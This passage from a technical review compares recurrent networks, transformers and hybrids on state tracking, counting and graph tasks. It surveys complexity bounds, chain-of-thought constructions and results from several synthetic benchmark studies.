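Aviss fine-tuned the model on 6,579 worked solutions to school mathematics problems and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It scored 61.11%, 15.15 percentage points above a transformer with the same fine-tuning. The score assumes an oracle that selects the best number of repetitions per token, from one to four, for each question, so it is an upper limit, and Aviss presents it as one.

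The small share makes two passes sufficient, but it also limits what the recurrence can carry. In the second pass, a layer receives only its neighbour's output from the first pass, so during training the recurrence within a layer reaches back one position. Information from further back has to come through attention. When the model generates text, the recurrence runs exactly, but a signal weighted by 3% at every step shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size after three steps unless the network amplifies it. The recurrence can therefore pass a little information from one token to the next, but it is poorly suited to keeping a count.

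### What a fixed number of iterations can compute

Each Newton iteration is a linear recurrence whose matrices depend on the result of the previous iteration. A fixed number of iterations is therefore a stack of that many linear recurrences, which is in PNC1 by the theorem of Merrill and colleagues. If some fixed number of iterations reaches the true states of a nonlinear recurrence on every input of every length, that recurrence is also in PNC1 and cannot solve the path problem unless every problem in L has circuits of depth $\log n \cdot \log^* n$.

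ParaGRU has a tighter limit because its Jacobians are diagonal. With logarithmic precision, three iterations can be computed in TC0, as Mamba can. If three iterations always suffice, ParaGRU is therefore limited to TC0 as well. If they fail on some inputs, the parallel model used in training and the step-by-step model used at inference give different results on those inputs.

If the number of iterations grows with log *n*, the total depth is about log² *n*, which is as much as any log-precision recurrence needs. Merrill and colleagues note that the running time proved for predictable systems matches their conditional lower bound for log-precision recurrences. However, the two results cover different recurrences, because the lower bound comes from a recurrence that follows a path through a graph, while the running time is guaranteed only for predictable systems.

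Predictability also limits memory, because the recurrences that are guaranteed to converge fast at a uniform rate are those that forget their distant past. If every step shrinks differences between states by 10%, a difference falls below a millionth of its size after 132 steps. One could then compute each state to that accuracy by starting from zero 132 positions earlier and running forward, which takes 132 serial steps for a text of any length.

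### Counters that must not forget

If two reset counters with limit 4 start at 0 and 1 and read the same letters, they stay different forever, whereas a contracting recurrence would merge them. A floor counter needs less memory of its starting value, because two copies that start at different values merge once both have hit the floor.

This difficulty can't be seen from the Lyapunov exponent alone. In the worked counter, the reset rule has slope 0, so the product of slopes along the true states becomes 0 at the first reset, which makes the counter extremely predictable by the definition. An error of 0.01 disappears at the next reset, but an error of 1 survives. The convergence theorem does not cover this case because it requires the slopes to shrink differences at one rate along every possible guess, and a guess that contains no resets has slope 1 throughout.

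A value-dependent counter that resets often is therefore hard for this method, at least when the network keeps the count as a single number. Another representation can make the same task easy. Parity takes up to *n* iterations when the network uses a counter that resets at 2, but only one when it uses a sign that flips, because the sign's update is linear. Tracking the order of five objects also has a small linear form, so a network that finds that form benefits from the parallel method. Gonzalez's dissertation includes the general version of this task, the group word problem, as a case study for Newton iterations. If the conjectures about L hold, no change of representation makes the path problem easy for this method on large graphs.

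The only counting task in the ParaRNN experiments is parity on strings of 100 symbols. A single ParaGRU or ParaLSTM cell reached 100% accuracy, while Mamba-2 and attention stayed near 50%. Danieli and colleagues capped the norm of the state weights at 0.9 for the other synthetic tasks, but had to remove the cap for parity because it made the task harder for the cells to solve. Tracking parity by flipping a sign gives a slope of −1 and a Lyapunov exponent of exactly zero, which is the boundary where the guarantee of fast convergence ends. The published iteration counts for ParaRNN come from the language models, which were trained with the cap.

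## Buying serial steps with more layers or written reasoning

Repeated approximation is a way to parallelize a sequential model. Engineers can also start with a parallel model and add serial steps. Each extra layer adds a step to a transformer, because each layer uses the output of the layer below. Writing a chain of thought also adds serial steps, because each token becomes input to the next pass.

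### One doubling per layer

Jump doubling finds the end of a path in about log *n* rounds, and these rounds correspond directly to layers. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies it on a task of repeated hops through a string. Each hop goes from a letter back to the most recent earlier copy of that letter, then lands on the letter just after the copy. In *baebcabebde*, the last "e" is at position 11 and the one before it is at position 8, so the first hop lands on position 9. The next three land on positions 8, 4 and 2.

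| Position | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | e | b | e |
| After one hop | none | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| After two hops | none | none | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| After four hops | none | none | none | none | 2 |

One attention layer turns each of the last three rows into the next. After two hops, position 11 stores the number 8. Its query matches position 8, which stores 2, and the layer copies the 2 to position 11. All positions do this at once. For *k* hops, Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, so four hops take four layers and a thousand hops take 11.

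Transformers learned this method in training. On strings of 100 letters, four-layer models learned to follow up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns matched the intermediate hops in the construction.

Recurrent models such as LSTMs and Mamba do badly here. On a string of *N* letters, they need either *k* layers or a state whose size grows like $N/k^6$. Their state is too small to keep the whole string, while attention can return to any position. Parallel access to the text therefore adds expressive power as well as restricting it.

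### Automata and graphs in about log *n* layers

The shortcut by Liu and colleagues runs any finite automaton in about log *n* layers by combining transition tables in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, adapted it to a transformer closer to those in use and counted the layers. In each round, every second surviving position fetches the table of the survivor before it and combines the two tables by lookup, and the other positions drop out. With separate weights for every layer, a round takes four layers, and the whole model needs

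$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. That is 69 layers for 65,536 symbols. Conversely, a model with 32 layers can handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144.

Those models need more layers, and so more weights, for longer strings. A looped transformer uses one set of weights at every length by running the same block of layers as many times as the input requires. Because every round uses the same weights, the block must work out which positions are still active by counting them and testing whether the count is even. This increases the depth to eight layers per round plus nine at the end, or 137 for 65,536 symbols. The implicit models built from Mamba-2 and Llama also repeat their layers, but they stop when the output settles.

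The same paper solves connectivity for general graphs, in which a node may have several outgoing edges. The model keeps a table of all pairs of nodes, and each round doubles the path length that the table covers. Node *i* reaches node *j* if it reaches some node *k* that reaches *j*. Each round takes two layers and the rest of the construction takes 18, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes. But the construction also uses a blank token for every triple (*i*, *k*, *j*), or about two million blanks for 128 nodes. For an 80-layer model, the paper gives a limit of 2.1 billion nodes, which would take about 10²⁸ blanks. In practice, input length would limit the size of the graph long before depth did.

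Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of even rearrangements of five objects, with lengths up to 1,024. For each model size, they recorded the last position *n* at which the best model was still at least 95% accurate. The fitted line for *d* layers was $d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$, which gives about 23 positions for six layers and 313 for 24. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the construction. Making a six-layer model eight times wider helped much less than adding layers, raising *n* from about 9 to 30. All these positions lie within the training lengths, so the experiment measures what the models learned at those lengths and does not test them on longer inputs.

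Extra layers also increase parallel depth. A stack of log *n* attention layers takes about log² *n* rounds, the same number theorists expect log-precision nonlinear recurrences to need. Unless NC equals P, no transformer with this many layers can solve P-complete problems such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit.

### One gate per written token

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens.

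Each token is the output of one gate. The position vector specifies which gate comes next and which two earlier values it takes as input. Attention fetches those values, and the feedforward network applies AND, OR or NOT. Suppose the circuit computes (NOT *x*₁) AND *x*₂ and the inputs are 0 and 1. The model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. A thousand gates take about a thousand tokens whether they form a chain or a shallow tree, so this construction gains nothing from a circuit's parallelism.

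The position vectors contain the circuit, so the model needs different weights for each input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) removes this dependence using a slightly modified layer normalisation. Its model runs a finite automaton by writing one state per input symbol and one final token for the answer. The last token written is the current state, and the number of tokens written so far determines which symbol to read next.

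The model can also simulate a Turing machine at one token per step. Each token records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To read the current cell, the model adds up the past movements to find the head's position, then looks up the last symbol written there. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

A very short trace adds almost no expressive power. Twenty tokens that are each 0 or 1 allow about a million traces. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one whose tokens all match what the model would write. With about log *n* tokens, the number of traces is polynomial in *n*, so a log-precision transformer stays in TC0.

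Longer reasoning traces help, and in one setting this has been proved without relying on any conjecture. Li and colleagues show that if every number has a fixed number of bits and the model rounds after each addition, a single pass can compute only functions in AC0, which excludes parity. With a trace as long as the input, the model can compute parity.

The derivations can look like ordinary mathematics. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, showed that a five-layer transformer of fixed width can evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo a prime by rewriting the whole expression after each operation, as in

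$$2\times(3+4)-5 \;\to\; 2\times 7-5 \;\to\; 14-5 \;\to\; 9.$$

No fixed-depth transformer of polynomial size can give the answer directly for expressions of every length unless TC0 equals NC1. However, rewriting the expression after each step takes about 10,000 tokens for 100 operations, not counting brackets and equals signs.

### The resetting total as a trace

Computing the capped total in parallel took several stages: running totals, binary searches, jump doubling and a scan. A written trace needs only one comparison per item. With a cap of 10 and the items 4, 5, 3, 8, 2, 6, the model writes the last row of this table from left to right.

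| Item | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous total | 0 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum | 4 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 16 |
| Over the cap? | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Token written | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

If the cap grows with the input, each total needs several digits, so *n* totals take about *n* log *n* tokens.

Training on such traces stays parallel. The training text contains the six items followed by the six totals. To predict the fifth total, the model needs the fourth total, 8, and the fifth item, 2, and both are already in the text. It can therefore make all six predictions at once. An LSTM cannot do this because its states do not appear in the text. A person or a program still has to do the serial work, but only once, when producing the trace.

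Li and colleagues tested whether a trace helps only because it gives the model more correct answers to learn from. They trained some models to output each running result at the position of the corresponding input, so these models received the same answers in training but could not read their earlier results. On the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, models without a trace mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the level of guessing, while models with a trace solved it. The trace therefore helps because it lets the model read its earlier results.

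### What a trace costs

Ordinary text seldom includes the intermediate steps behind it. For example, people write down the answer to a calculation more often than every running total. When the training text lacks these steps, a model has to discover them by trial, for instance by writing many attempts and learning from those that end in the right answer. It must write each attempt token by token, so this part of training is no longer fully parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not imply that a model can learn to use intermediate steps well.

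Learning to write a reasoning trace does not guarantee success on longer inputs either. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that in the arithmetic experiments by Feng and colleagues, models trained on up to 15 operands generalized only to 18.

The model also has to generate the trace every time it answers. Running an automaton on 65,536 symbols takes 65,537 written tokens, each with its own pass through the network, while the 69-layer construction needs one pass. For the hop task, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer of moderate width needs at least *k* written tokens for *k* hops, while a deeper model needs about log *k* layers.

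Tokens that carry no intermediate values don't add serial steps. In an experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a language model wrote a row of dots as long as the usual derivation and did no better than when it answered directly. Dots can give a model more parallel workspace, but a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 with any polynomial number of them.

The same problem arises when a conversation depends on something nobody has written down. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The fast version's answers implied that the number was below 41 and then that it was above 70. The version with written reasoning chose 42 but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, so writing something down does not ensure that the model uses it.

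*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in three older open models. Written reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems and at most 4.6 on two sets of mostly factual questions. The paper attributes the gap to serial depth, but its assignment of benchmarks to complexity classes is a rough heuristic. The easier mathematics set needs only two to eight steps per problem, and these models have 28 to 64 layers, so the gap probably reflects what the models learned to do in a single pass. The theorem that motivated the study, an unconditional limit on composing functions, constrains the 28-layer model only when the prompt length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

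### Does state tracking need sequential training?

Mozer and colleagues regard written reasoning as an inefficient workaround and argue for recurrence inside the model. They point out that information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so if each state depends on the one before it, each must sit in a higher layer, and the model eventually runs out of layers. Looping the layers raises this limit but does not remove it. They conclude that following an arbitrary update over an unlimited text requires serial dependence between positions during training.

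The argument about layers assumes that the model computes each state from the previous one. Many tasks don't require this, and the paper accepts that log *n* layers are enough for finite automata. A single DeltaNet layer with reflections can track five objects at any sequence length with a few bits per number, although it trains with a scan. The paper lists DeltaNet as a promising direction, which is hard to reconcile with its general conclusion.

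The conclusion is more plausible for the path problem, whose update has no short summary. Even there, the known conjectures imply at most about log² *n* rounds, far fewer than *n*.

Written traces are a more direct counterexample to the tradeoff, because a transformer can train on them entirely in parallel and then carry out any polynomial-time computation while generating. The training text must contain the intermediate states, but training does not have to compute them in order. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge this added power and object mainly to its inefficiency. They find it odd for a model to keep writing reminders of things that people track without effort, such as the relationship between two characters in a novel.

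Their claim is strongest when the update has no short summary, repeated approximation converges slowly, and nobody has recorded the states. Training may then have to run the recurrence step by step, though this is unproven. They propose two ways to reduce the serial work. Developers could train a transformer in parallel first and add recurrence later, or update the state once per block of text. With 64-token blocks, a text of 65,536 tokens would need 1,024 serial steps.

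### Tools as memory outside the model

A recurrent model gains less from written reasoning than a transformer does. Its state has a fixed number of bits, and the state at the end of the input determines everything the model writes afterwards, so written reasoning cannot recover information the state has lost. A transformer can use attention to reread both the input and its written reasoning. Zubić and colleagues asked which external tools would make up for the information a recurrent model loses.

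A tool with finitely many internal states adds almost no expressive power. The model could store the tool's state itself, using about $\log_2 m$ extra bits of memory for a tool with *m* states. For example, a tool that reports whether the input contained an odd number of 1s saves the model one bit. The result does not cover a tool that can run arbitrary programs on the whole input, since such a tool could do the entire computation itself.

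An unbounded tape lets a model with a small fixed state carry out any computation, even if the model can only read or write one cell at a time and move one cell left or right. For example, a model without a tape needs at least $2^n$ states to compare two strings of *n* bits, because it must be in a different state for every possible first string. With a tape that holds the input, one model of constant size can go back and forth to compare strings of any length bit by bit.

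A single linear recurrence layer whose matrices contain only 0s and 1s is enough to control the tape. Such a layer normally cannot choose its matrix based on a value it is still computing, but here the tape returns that value as the next input, which can determine the matrix. Each command takes a serial step, as a written token does, and longer computations need more commands. The model can still process the commands and the tape's replies in parallel during training if the training text records them. The theorems cover only what the model can express, so they do not show that training would find the right commands.

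## Synthetic tests that compare the architectures

The theorems don't establish what networks learn through training. To study that, researchers train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, for which a program can generate any number of examples with correct answers. They then test the networks on new inputs, often longer than any in training. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022) set the pattern for these tests. It ranked tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them and tested each network on inputs longer than those in training. Later studies use several of its tasks, and some use its rule that a model has solved a task if its accuracy is at least 90%.

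### Counting past the training range

One basic task is to count the letters in a string of identical letters, giving the running total at each one. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) trained transformers with up to four layers on strings of 50 letters and tested them on strings of 100. With three of the five position encodings, the models got every count up to 50 right and every count above 50 wrong. The models also learned to reproduce the list of numbers from 1 to 100, which was in the training data, but this didn't help them count.

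In a second version, each string began with a starting number, such as 45, and the model counted up from there. The models so wrote numbers up to 100 in training, although no training string had more than 50 letters in a row. Four-layer transformers with rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, now reached 98.9% on the larger counts. The other four model versions reached between 46% and 84%. The rotary model also failed once the test strings were four times as long as the training ones.

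The rotary model did worst on counting modulo 10, which is a reset counter with limit 10. It scored 11.8% even at the training length, while two- and four-layer models that add a position vector to each token scored 100% on the longer strings. Models with the same layers can differ this much because rotary encoding changes only the queries and keys. In a string of identical letters, every value vector is the same, so their average is the same whatever the attention weights are.

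Chang and Bisk ran the same tasks on recurrent networks. A single LSTM layer generalised perfectly to the longer strings. A simple recurrent network did too, except that it fell slightly short when counting several kinds of letter at once. S4, Mamba and RWKV-6 generalised much worse, and Chang and Bisk suspect that these models' linear updates are too inflexible.

But a linear recurrence can express a plain count, so a failure to count isn't due to a lack of expressive power. Instead, training may set the factor that multiplies the old state slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, the state is 39.5 after 50 letters and 63.4 after 100. The read-out can learn that 39.5 stands for 50, but no training example shows what 63.4 stands for.

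Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, tested longer extrapolation by training two-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 symbols and evaluating them on sequences of up to 2,048. They compared xLSTM, which some of them developed, with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with an extra factor that can shrink the whole state. The table gives the scores at lengths 128 and 2,048.

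| Model | Most frequent symbol | Parity | Sum modulo 5 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, mLSTM cells only | 1.000, 0.763 | 0.013, 0.003 | 0.314, 0.283 | 0.088, 0.003 |
| xLSTM, half sLSTM cells | 1.000, 0.742 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.998, 0.366 | 0.352, 0.012 | 0.425, 0.383 | 0.272, 0.009 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.991, 0.268 | 0.060, 0.003 | 0.361, 0.328 | 0.141, 0.004 |
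| Gated DeltaNet, negative factors allowed | 1.000, 0.317 | 1.000, 0.472 | 0.495, 0.452 | 1.000, 0.667 |

Only the model with a nonlinear recurrence, the sLSTM, tracked state perfectly at every length. Allowing negative factors let Gated DeltaNet learn parity and the order of three objects at the training length, but it lost much of that ability on longer inputs.

Hartl and colleagues had predicted the counting results from the architectures' gates. The mLSTM has separate gates for forgetting and writing. Mamba-2 ties the two together, much like the GRU, which is known to count poorly. DeltaNet replaces what it has stored under a key, which works against accumulating a total. The prediction fits the first column of the table but not every counting task. On strings of "a"s followed by equally many "b"s, Gated DeltaNet with negative factors scored 0.983 at length 2,048, ahead of both xLSTM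 versions (0.892 and 0.834). With a third block of "c"s, its score fell to 0.233.

A parity score of 0.003 can't be the share of correct answers to a yes-or-no question, because guessing gives 0.5. The scoring probably required every answer in a running series to be right, so these scores aren't comparable with parity scores from other studies.

The difficulty of counting also depends on the form of the task. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 architectures on 16 small tasks and found that counting was hard for virtually all of them. The models read 124 symbols before seeing which four symbols they must report counts for. They must therefore keep a separate count for every symbol that might come up, whereas an LSTM that counts one letter needs a single number.

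### The order of five objects

In the standard test of state tracking since 2024, a model reports the order of five objects after a series of rearrangements. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used this test in their 2024 study of S4 and Mamba. According to Zuhri and colleagues, that study paired the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, called A₅, with addition modulo 60. Both tasks have 60 possible states, but the order of the inputs matters only in the first.

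Santoni ran a broader comparison in 2026. The models trained on sequences of 3 to 40 inputs, and the scores are final-answer accuracies at lengths from 40 to 256. Guessing gives 0.008 on S₅ (all 120 orders of five items), 0.017 on A₅, 0.5 on parity and 0.2 on tracking a position on a cycle.

| Model | S₅ | A₅ | Parity | Position on a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
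| LSTM | 0.995 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transformer | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.506 | 0.238 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.569 | 0.650 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.615 |
| DeltaProduct, two reflections | 0.688 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.684 |
| Permutation-diagonal | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.807 | 0.986 |
| Yggdrasil | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

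The transformer and Mamba-2 results agree with the conditional limits on those architectures. One layer of the permutation-diagonal model can run any finite automaton, yet after training the model was no better than guessing on S₅ and A₅, which shows that a model can be able to express a task and still fail to learn it.

The S₅ column also shows that accuracy rose with the number of reflections per token, from 0.018 with one to 0.688 with two and 0.935 with four. A rearrangement of five objects can take up to four swaps, and each swap is one reflection. But the number of swaps isn't the whole explanation, because Gated DeltaNet learned A₅ with one reflection per token, and A₅ also includes rearrangements that take four swaps, such as moving all five objects round in a circle.

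Zuhri and colleagues got much worse results for the parallel architectures. They tested modular addition and A₅ at the training length of 128. Attention models and both families of linear recurrence scored near zero, while LSTMs and GRUs did substantially better. Their DeltaProduct model used two reflections per token, as did one that Santoni trained to 0.999 on longer sequences.

At least three differences could account for the disagreement. Zuhri and colleagues did not allow DeltaProduct negative factors, which are necessary for tracking. They trained for at most 12,500 steps, compared with 100,000 in the other study. They also counted a sequence as correct only if all its answers were right. A model that is right 99% of the time at each position, with independent errors, gets only 28% of 128-symbol sequences entirely right. The two tables together are therefore better evidence of how much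 the setup matters than of what DeltaProduct can learn. On recalling and copying earlier tokens, the same benchmark gave nearly the opposite ranking, with attention ahead and nonlinear recurrences performing poorly.

An experiment by Elsayed and colleagues suggests one reason why a linear recurrence may track objects well on short inputs and lose them on long ones. They simulated a shell game with five cups, using a reflection to carry out each swap. With reflections alone, the state gave the ball's exact position at every length. They then added each input to the same state, as a memory such as DeltaNet normally does. After 32 swaps, a linear read-out found the ball 60% of the time when the added vector was a quarter of the size of the state, and 30% of the time when it was the same size. A DeltaNet layer must therefore learn to write almost nothing while it tracks objects, and the effect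 of a small remaining write may not show up at training lengths.

### Resets

The fifth task in Santoni's comparison is arithmetic modulo a small number with operator precedence. In 2 + 3 × 4, a model must keep the finished part of the sum separate from the current product. A digit after a multiplication sign multiplies the current product, while a digit after a plus sign starts a new one, which is a reset. The GRU, the LSTM, both DeltaProduct models, the permutation-diagonal model and Yggdrasil solved this task. The transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet did not.

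When Santoni made the upper layers of Yggdrasil choose their matrices from the token alone, without the state of the layer below, accuracy fell to chance. The lower layer can supply the context that the token lacks because the reset depends on an earlier symbol, the operator, and not on the current product.

In a reset counter, the count itself triggers the reset. The only reset counters in these comparisons are modular, and the remainder shortcut works for them. None of the studies compares the architectures on a counter that takes steps of different sizes and returns to exactly 0, a counter that can't fall below 0, or a total with a cap that grows with the input.

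Zubić and colleagues proved that, for one kind of counter, a linear recurrence needs a larger state as the range grows. Training a linear and a nonlinear recurrence on this counter, with the state size fixed and the range increasing, would directly test whether the theorem describes what networks learn.

### Graph paths

In their 2026 paper on linear recurrences, Merrill and colleagues chose test tasks to match their theorems. They compared DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba, a transformer and a nonlinear recurrence, all with two layers and a width of 256. Size means the number of nodes in the graph task and of matrices in the matrix tasks. Each task had 70,000 training examples and 20,000 validation examples with sizes from 1 to 100. Three test sets of 10,000 examples covered sizes 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300. Training ended after 60,000 steps, or earlier if accuracy at the training sizes reached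 100% three times in a row.

On the first task, the path problem, all five models reached high accuracy on graphs of up to 100 nodes. On larger graphs, the nonlinear recurrence stayed nearly perfect, while the other four models became much less accurate. Merrill and colleagues interpreted this as consistent with their conditional separation between linear and nonlinear recurrences.

The experiment tests a much easier problem than the general one, though. The program that generates the graphs splits the nodes 0 to *n* into two groups and links the nodes of each group in increasing order. This always produces two separate paths, and the task is to decide whether nodes 0 and *n* lie on the same one. For example, if the groups are {0, 1, 3, 6} and {2, 4, 5}, the edges are (0,1), (1,3), (2,4), (3,6) and (4,5).

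A model can answer this question by counting switches between the paths instead of following one. Two consecutive numbers are on the same path if an edge joins them, and on different paths otherwise. Going from 0 to 6 takes six steps. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 5 have an edge, so the other four switch paths. An even number of switches leads back to the original path, so 0 and 6 are connected.

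The task is therefore a parity problem, which is in TC0 and needs one bit of state once the model has recognised the short edges. The conditional limit on linear recurrences doesn't apply to these graphs, so their failure beyond 100 nodes must have another cause. DeltaNet, for instance, can compute parity only if its factors can be negative, and Merrill and colleagues don't list the range of those factors among the trained models' settings. The nonlinear recurrence may have learned to follow the path or to flip a bit, and its accuracy doesn't show which. Graphs in which many paths run side by side and merge would be a harder test and closer to the theorem.

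### Matrix products

The other two tasks of Merrill and colleagues involve multiplying a sequence of 3×3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. In the first, the model must output one entry of the running product, modulo a fixed prime, after each matrix. The nonlinear recurrence, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 were nearly perfect at the training sizes, and their accuracy fell only moderately on longer sequences. Mamba and the transformer did poorly at all sizes, even the training sizes.

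This agrees with the theory, which ranks DeltaNet and RWKV-7 as more expressive than Mamba and the transformer. But the task is a finite automaton, because a product taken modulo a prime has only finitely many possible values. With the prime 3, there are 11,232 invertible matrices. The task is therefore like the five-object test with more states. It can't show whether DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are more expressive than permutation-diagonal models, which can also run any finite automaton. The transformer's failure is also expected at this depth, since Merrill and Sabharwal found that even six layers track five objects for only about 23 positions.

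The last task uses ordinary whole numbers, and the model must decide whether the top-left entry of the final product is 0. The nonlinear recurrence, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 were perfect or nearly perfect at all sizes up to 300. The transformer's accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training sizes. Mamba stayed well below the best models but improved as the sequences grew longer.

These scores are hard to interpret, partly because the share of "zero" answers changes with length. The random entries are 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the answer is "zero" in 10% of cases for one matrix and in 19% for two. Merrill and colleagues describe their datasets as balanced, but they list balancing as optional for this task. If they didn't balance the data, a model could gain accuracy on longer inputs just because one answer had become more common, which might explain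 Mamba's improvement.

The other difficulty is that the root-mean-square size of an entry grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every matrix. It reaches about 10⁶⁴ after 300 matrices, far beyond the range of a 32-bit number. The successful models must therefore have used some easier regularity than the exact product. That regularity may come from an optional cap that the program can apply to intermediate values when it computes the labels. With the cap, the labels on long sequences no longer describe the true product.

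### Seeds, settings and model size

These studies also differ in how many training runs stand behind each score and in how the researchers chose the run to report.

| Study | Training sizes | Largest test size | Random seeds | Run reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Bisk | counts up to 50 | 100 | 5 | best seed, best moment in training |
| Hartl and colleagues | up to 128 | 2,048 | 5 | best seed |
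| Merrill and colleagues | 1 to 100 | 300 | not stated | not stated |
| Santoni | 3 to 40 | 256 | 3 | best on validation data |
| Zuhri and colleagues | 128 | 128 | 1 | best of three learning rates |

The best of several runs is a reasonable measure of what an architecture can learn, but it doesn't show how often training succeeds. If each run has a 20% chance of learning a task, a study that uses one seed has a 20% chance of reporting success, while a study that reports the best of five seeds has a 67% chance. Two studies can therefore report results of 1.000 and near 0 for the same architecture with the same reliability.

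The rule for selecting models can also favour those that extrapolate. Santoni picked model sizes and settings by accuracy on longer validation sequences, after eight search trials for each model and task. Merrill and colleagues stopped training once a model was perfect at the training sizes, though further training might still have changed its method. They list one setting per model, and their main text and appendix give different learning rates and batch sizes. Hartl and colleagues tried three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay.

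Models can also fail on longer inputs because their training examples were too short. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), Mamba's accuracy collapsed once the test images had more than about four times as many tokens as the training images. Adding layers improved its overall accuracy but didn't raise this limit. Transformers extrapolated well on the same task, which fits the view that position encoding, rather than attention itself, often limits them on long inputs. A model tested on 256 symbols may therefore fail if it was trained on 40 but succeed if it was trained on 100.

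Success at the training sizes is just as ambiguous, because every task of bounded size has a solution that works only up to that size. The parity models of Liu and colleagues seem to have learned such a solution, a lookup. Agreement between a model's score and its complexity class is stronger evidence when the model fails even at the training sizes, as Mamba and the transformer did on matrix products modulo a prime. Even then, the evidence comes only from two-layer models, with one setting listed for each.

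Model size can reverse a ranking. *CogScale* (2026) reports the mean and spread over ten seeds for models with about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 parameters, using the best of five learning rates. On one pattern task, an encoder–decoder transformer had the highest value (0.80) of seven architectures at the smallest size and the lowest (0.00) of six at the largest. At the middle size, its mean was 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.26 between seeds, so a study with one seed and one size could have ranked it almost anywhere.

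## Hybrid models and evidence from language models at scale

Training small networks only on swaps or parity shows what an architecture can learn from those tasks. Ordinary text requires many kinds of prediction, and a model might do well on it without ever tracking a long series of changes. The best evidence on whether limits on expressive power matter for ordinary text comes from hybrids, language models that combine attention layers with linear recurrences.

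Linear recurrent layers can track order, but their state is too small to store a long text word for word. Attention layers can return to any earlier token but struggle to track order. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers in trained hybrids compute the query that attention uses to look up an earlier token.

### A lookup through shuffled pointers

Merrill and colleagues prove in *Olmo Hybrid* that a hybrid model can do more than either of its parts alone. In their example task, the input is a list of *n* bits, five pointers into the list, and a series of swaps between the pointers. The answer is the bit that the first pointer selects after the swaps. Program code has this form when variables exchange values and one of them then indexes a list.

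To show the method with three pointers, suppose the list is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the pointers *a*, *b* and *c* start at positions 4, 1 and 5.

| Step | Pointers *a*, *b*, *c* | Bits at those positions |
|---|---|---|
| start | 4, 1, 5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| swap *a* and *b* | 1, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| swap *b* and *c* | 1, 5, 4 | 0, 1, 0 |
| swap *a* and *b* | 5, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 0 |

The recurrence can swap the pointers first, and then attention fetches the bit at position 5. Or attention can fetch the three bits first, and then the recurrence swaps them. Both orders give 1.

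With five pointers, no log-precision transformer solves the task at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. The limit on recurrences doesn't depend on a conjecture, and it also applies to nonlinear recurrences. The *n* bits come before the pointers, so a recurrence would have to store all of them, but at log precision its state holds only O(log *n*) bits.

The text lists this task's swaps in advance, so they are not value-dependent. Hybrids with a fixed number of layers also stay within PNC1, so the conditional limit on the path problem applies to them.

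Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer models on short Python-like programs of this kind. The table gives the accuracy of the best run at 128 updates, 128 bits, or both. Guessing gives 0.2 on the first task and 0.5 on the others.

| Task | Transformer | Linear recurrence | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a variable after updates | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
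| One bit from a list | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bit at a shuffled pointer | 0.54 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

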